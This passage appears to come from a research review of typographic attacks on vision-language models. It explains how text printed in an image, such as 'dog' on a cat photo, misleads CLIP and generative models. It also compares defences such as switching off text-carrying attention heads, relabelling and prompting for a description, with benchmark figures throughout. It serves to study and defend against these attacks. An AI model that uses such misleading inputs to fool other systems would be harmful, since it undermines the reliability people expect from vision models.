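We can infer little about reading from the low rate of spoiled answers, because these attacks come with questions about what the picture shows. To test reading, Lu and colleagues used 500 questions each from TextVQA and ST-VQA, which both ask about text in scenes. Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80.5% of its original score when two edited copies had to agree. The model must sometimes have given the same wrong answer for both copies, perhaps because it guessed a brand from the shape of the bottle once the name was gone. Requiring three copies to agree raised the figure to 83.2%, but corrected slightly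 fewer attacks. With a single edited copy and no comparison, the model kept 40.5%.

QuISE reduces reading ability more than read-or-ignore training, which preserved almost all of the same model's reading ability on RIO-Bench. QuISE also needs several extra calls to the model for each question. However, it requires no training and did not turn any correct answer wrong on 9,006 recognition questions about clean images. Lu and colleagues tested reading on three open models, using only clean images. A sign with a false word printed nearby would be harder for QuISE, because it would have to replace the false word and leave the sign unchanged.

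## Why does a printed word override the picture?

When CLIP labels a photograph of a cat with the word "dog" printed on it as a dog, the image's vector is closer to the label "dog" than to the label "cat". CLIP may have learned to rely on printed text because of the captions in its training data, or the design of its vision encoder may make text stand out. The choice of labels may also contribute, because neither "cat" nor "dog" fully describes a picture that contains both a cat and the word "dog". In a generative model, the language model can also affect whether the answer follows the word or the picture.

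### Captions that repeat the text in a picture

A photograph of a book cover on the web may well have the book's title as its caption. To match the two, CLIP only has to read the title. If the training data contains enough such pairs, CLIP learns to match images with captions by reading, and printing "dog" on a photograph of a cat then makes it a closer match to the label "dog".

*SCAM* offers indirect support for this explanation. It compares ten ViT-B/16 models that the OpenCLIP team trained on different collections of web pictures and captions. The table shows their percentage accuracy on SCAM's photographs of handwritten notes.

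| Training collection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions that overlap with ImageNet's categories | 91.8 |
| CommonPool, pictures that overlap with ImageNet's categories | 91.0 |
| CommonPool, basic filter | 90.1 |
| CommonPool, no filter | 88.7 |
| DataComp, large | 80.1 |
| CommonPool, LAION-style filter | 79.2 |
| CommonPool, CLIP filter | 71.2 |
| LAION-2B | 69.2 |
| LAION-400M | 69.0 |
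| DataComp, extra large | 68.4 |

The CommonPool rows are the fairest comparison because they start from the same pool. The CLIP filter, which lowered accuracy by almost 18 points, keeps only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores as similar. That model gets just 40.1% of the handwritten-note photographs right, so it probably gives high scores to pairs whose captions repeat the text in the picture, and such pairs would then make up a larger share of the filtered collection. Other filters discarded data without lowering accuracy, so the smaller collection can't be the whole explanation.

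*SCAM* doesn't report how often the captions in each collection repeat visible text, or how well each of the ten models reads. The CLIP filter may have produced a better model overall that reads more accurately and is therefore easier to mislead. Removing the captions that repeat visible text, while keeping the size and quality of the collection the same, would test the explanation directly.

### The design of the encoder

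Encoder design had a smaller effect than training data. With the same training data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8% on the handwritten notes and CLIP models averaged 69.0%. Both used vision transformers, so the difference may come from SigLIP's training objective rather than the encoder's structure. Among OpenAI's models, vision transformers averaged 43.6% and ResNets, an older type of network, averaged 35.8%.

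Training data made a much larger difference to ViT-L/14, which scored 40.1% with OpenAI's data, 62.5% with LAION-2B and 74.7% with the extra-large CommonPool.

*SCAM* also reports that models with smaller patches, the squares into which a vision transformer divides a picture, are generally easier to mislead. Smaller patches may preserve more of each letter's shape. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B scored 74.7% with 32-pixel patches and 69.2% with 16-pixel patches. But four larger models, all with 14-pixel patches, ranged from 61.9% to 70.9%. That spread is wider than the 5.5-point difference between the two ViT-B models, so patch size is at most a minor part of the explanation.

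### Switching off the heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked inside CLIP for the parts that carry a printed word into the picture's vector, which comparing finished models can't reveal. They studied five OpenCLIP models, in which attention heads collect information from all the image patches into one special vector, the class token. Each head gives some patches more weight than others.

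The researchers first trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the printed word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs. They scored each head by how much of the class token's attention to patches went to the text:

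text score = attention to text patches / attention to all patches.

They then went down the ranking, switching off one head at a time so that it no longer added anything to the class token. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text. The search ended when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point or ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

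The table shows the results in percent, with the change on clean images in percentage points. RTA-100 is the set of photographs with paper tags, and ImageNet-100 is the set of clean images. In the word test, the model saw a picture containing a word and had to choose that word from a short list.

| Model | Heads switched off | RTA-100, before and after | ImageNet-100, change | Word test, before and after |
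|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 56.3 to 68.3 | +0.6 | 55.5 to 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 54.4 to 71.0 | −0.2 | 65.8 to 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 53.1 to 68.3 | −0.3 | 63.5 to 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 50.0 to 62.0 | −0.7 | 65.1 to 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.0 to 72.9 | −0.3 | 74.8 to 54.5 |

Switching off a few heads made all five models harder to mislead and worse at reading, but hardly affected how well they recognized objects in clean images. This is good evidence that those heads help cause the errors, because nothing else in the model changed.

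The heads don't account for the whole effect. On ImageNet photographs with added text, switching them off recovered 60% to 73% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model. Blurring the text recovered 79% to 90%, even though a blurred word still covers part of the picture, so some of the word's influence seems to reach the class token through other heads.

Hufe and colleagues also link reading to training data. They write that printed words were easier to identify in a model trained on X-rays, which often carry markers such as "R", than in one trained on photographs of skin. But they state the opposite in a heading in the accompanying figure, so the comparison adds little support to the training explanation.

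### A second way to find the heads

A head can attend to text without passing on much information about it, so Liu and colleagues examined what each head adds to the class token. For every head in the last fifth of the network, they trained a small network that breaks the head's output into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to ducks and another to writing.

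Two scores were used to pick out the heads that handle text. One measures how similar the images that most activate a feature are to one another. Images that activate a duck feature look alike, but a text feature responds to watermarks, product labels and engraved plaques, which have little in common except writing. Heads whose features respond to dissimilar images are therefore likely to be text heads. This method doesn't need labelled images or added text.

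The other score measures how much of a feature's activation comes from a region where the researchers have printed text. If T is the average contribution of a text patch and O that of any other patch, then

text share = T / (T + O).

Liu and colleagues switched off the selected heads by making the class token ignore all patches in those heads. An adaptive version switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text. The table shows average accuracy for five models, in percent. The last column uses the photographs made by Materzyńska and colleagues.

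| How the researchers chose the heads | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None switched off | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
| Dyslexify's method | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Dissimilar images | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 |
| Text share | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 |
| Dissimilar images, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 |

The most improved model's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The largest model lost 3.3 points on clean images when the researchers chose heads by dissimilar images, more than the 1% maximum given in the paper's abstract. The adaptive version reduced that loss to 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much reading ability the models lost.

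They also checked whether switching off random heads would have the same effect. For each model, they tested 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the chosen set and drawn from the same layers. On average, switching off a random set raised accuracy on images with added text by at most 7.9 points, and it lowered accuracy in three of the five models. Switching off the chosen heads gave better accuracy than the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. The random sets also reduced accuracy on clean images far more, so the chosen heads do seem to specialise in text.

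### Letter shapes or meaning?

A head may respond to the printed word "dog" without representing its meaning. Liu and colleagues repeated their ranking of heads with scrambled letter shapes in place of real words. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14, so the heads apparently respond to anything that looks like writing. In the smaller model, even a plain border produced a fairly useful ranking, so some of its "text heads" may respond to borders in general.

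*Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) studied the same question with pairs of words. Some pairs have the same meaning but look different, such as "sofa" and "couch", while others look similar but differ in meaning, such as "desert" and "dessert". The vectors for the first kind of pair should be close together if a model represents meaning, and those for the second kind should be close together if it mainly represents letter shapes.

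Wang and Ma tracked these differences through the layers. The models separated meanings better in the later layers, but mostly because they got better at telling spellings apart. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the final block. This suggests that through most of the network, the models treat a word largely as a visual pattern.

That is compatible with the training explanation. A model trained on many pictures that contain the letters d-o-g and have "dog" in the caption can learn to link the two without learning what the word means. It also means the classifiers in *Dyslexify*, which identified printed words almost perfectly, may have relied on spelling.

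But letter shapes alone can't easily explain every result. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that respond to both photographs of a subject and its written name, so the two kinds of information converge somewhere in the encoder. Wang and Ma's results suggest that this happens late.

### Labels that mention the word

Cheng and colleagues argue that CLIP's encoder extracts both the object and the printed word, and that the mistake comes from labels that mention only one of them, not from the encoder. They tested this on 500 ImageNet pictures, each with a random wrong category printed on it.

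One set of labels had the form "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog". A second set added "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on top of it" and the equivalent for a dog. With the second set, accuracy under attack rose by 30% for a small CLIP model and by 58% for a larger one (apparently percentage points).

A simplified calculation shows why the extra labels could help. Suppose a photograph of a cat has "dog" printed on it, and a label scores 0.5 for naming the right object and 0.6 for containing the printed word. With the plain labels, "dog" beats "cat" by 0.6 to 0.5. The longer labels both contain the printed word, so only the object separates them, and the cat label wins by 1.1 to 0.6.

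This experiment shows that the picture's vector still contains information about the cat. The encoder still contributes to the error, though, because the plain labels worked well until the printed word changed that vector. The error depends on both the vector and the labels. The longer labels are not a practical defence, because whoever writes them has to know the attack word in advance.

### Asking for a description first

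Generative models have no fixed set of label vectors, so Cheng and colleagues changed the instructions instead. The table shows the average accuracy gap, in percentage points, on the small version of TypoD. The LLaVA-1.6 version used has a 13-billion-parameter language model.

| Instruction before the answer | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| Focus on the visual aspects | 31.6 | 32.4 |
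| Describe the picture | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| Describe it in visual detail | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| Focus on the visual aspects and describe them in detail | 19.7 | 12.7 |
| Do the same, then add details missed the first time | 18.2 | 11.3 |

Telling LLaVA-1.6 to focus on the visual aspects made almost no difference, but asking it for a description nearly halved the gap, so writing the description seems to matter more than the instruction to look carefully. Once LLaVA-1.6 has written "a cat on a sofa", its language model can use that sentence as further evidence when choosing an answer.

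Some of the benefit may have little to do with misleading text. With the longest instruction, the extra writing also helped on counting questions without misleading text, raising LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 74.4% to 92.3%. Asking the model to write an equally long passage on another subject would show how much the content of the description matters.

### What attention maps can show

Cheng and colleagues explain both results by a shift in the vision encoder's attention. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a particular output. CLIP's map was brightest around the cat's face for the label "cat" and around the printed word for "dog". With a prompt for a description, the highlighted area in LLaVA's maps likewise moved from the word towards the objects.

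The maps can't show that the labels changed the image encoder's attention, because CLIP's image encoder never receives the labels. It produces the same vector for a picture whichever label CLIP compares it with. A new label changes the map because it changes which parts of that vector matter for the score. LLaVA's image encoder doesn't receive the question either, so a description can change what the language model does with the picture's vectors, but not the vectors themselves.

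The maps also come from only a few example pictures, and even many more wouldn't show whether attention to a word causes a wrong answer. After Waseda and colleagues trained LLaVA to ignore text, it answered "computer monitor" while still attending to the word "iMac", so attention to text doesn't always determine the answer.

Hufe and colleagues tested the causal claim by changing the attention in the heads they had identified. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value α between 0 and 1 and scaled its attention to the patches to sum to 1 − α. Raising α reduced the information reaching the class token from the patches and weakened the attack, while lowering α strengthened it. (The figure's caption reverses the direction.) This establishes, as an attention map cannot, that attention in those heads affects CLIP's answer.

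### The language model

All the LLaVA models in *SCAM* use a vision encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. When that CLIP model classifies the handwritten-note photographs itself, by comparing image and text vectors, it identifies the object in only about a third of them, whereas the largest LLaVA identifies it in most. Unless LLaVA's training greatly changed the encoder, the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify most of the objects, and the language model must extract it better than CLIP's vector comparison does.

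*SCAM* concludes that larger language models resist misleading text better. The table gives the accuracy lost to handwriting, in percentage points.

| Family and size of language model, in billions of parameters | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6: 7, 13 and 34 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3: 4, 12 and 27 | 39.2 | 47.1 | 15.8 |

In both families, the largest model did much better than the others, but the middle one did worse than the smallest. The LLaVA models also differ in their language models, since the largest uses Hermes-Yi and the 13-billion-parameter one uses Vicuna. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, lost 27.9 points, about twice as much as the largest LLaVA. Larger models didn't reliably do better on RIO-Bench either. *SCAM* reports that the larger language models also did better on tests of reading, so they didn't gain robustness by reading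 less.

*SCAM* suggests that the smaller LLaVA and Gemma models lost so much accuracy because their vision encoders are weak, particularly OpenAI's. But OpenAI's encoder can't explain Gemma's results, because Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder. A SigLIP model used on its own did far better on the handwritten notes than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The two encoders aren't identical and the tasks differ, but a robust type of encoder evidently doesn't guarantee a robust generative model.

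*SCAM* ran a more direct test by replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had seemed safer when used as a contrastive model. The language model, training data and training method stayed the same. Robustness did not clearly improve, and overall performance fell. *SCAM* calls the experiment preliminary, and a different encoder or longer training might change the outcome. These results agree with the RIO-Bench finding that training the language model alone worked almost as well as training it together with the encoder.

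### From CLIP to generative models

Most of these explanations are compatible. Captions that repeat visible text could teach CLIP to read, the text heads could carry the word into the picture's vector, and plain labels could then turn the word into a wrong answer. The evidence is strongest for the heads and labels, because changing either one in an otherwise unchanged model changes its answers. The comparisons of encoder types and language models mostly involve finished models that differ in several ways, so they show only a correlation. The training comparison is better controlled, but attributing its result to repeated text in captions is still an inference.

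The results for CLIP's heads don't carry over easily to generative models. CLIP compares labels with a single vector, taken from the class token, so blocking the heads that add text information to that token removes much of the word's influence. LLaVA's language model receives vectors for the individual patches, which can still contain information about the word when the class token no longer does. Hufe and colleagues expect this to limit how well their method works in such models.

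Liu and colleagues switched off text heads in the vision encoders of three families of generative models and tested the models on RIO-Bench's object questions. They identified the heads in each model's own encoder rather than assuming they would correspond to CLIP's. Accuracy rose slightly for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. For the InternVL3.5 model in their closest comparison, the number of correct answers changed by at most three out of 3,166.

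In Gemma, switching off random heads worked about as well as switching off the chosen ones when the attack words were easy or medium difficulty. Switching off the chosen heads did better only on the hard words, by 28 correct answers. So although these heads explain much of CLIP's weakness, they explain very little of the weakness in these generative models, where changing the instructions or the language model has had much larger effects.
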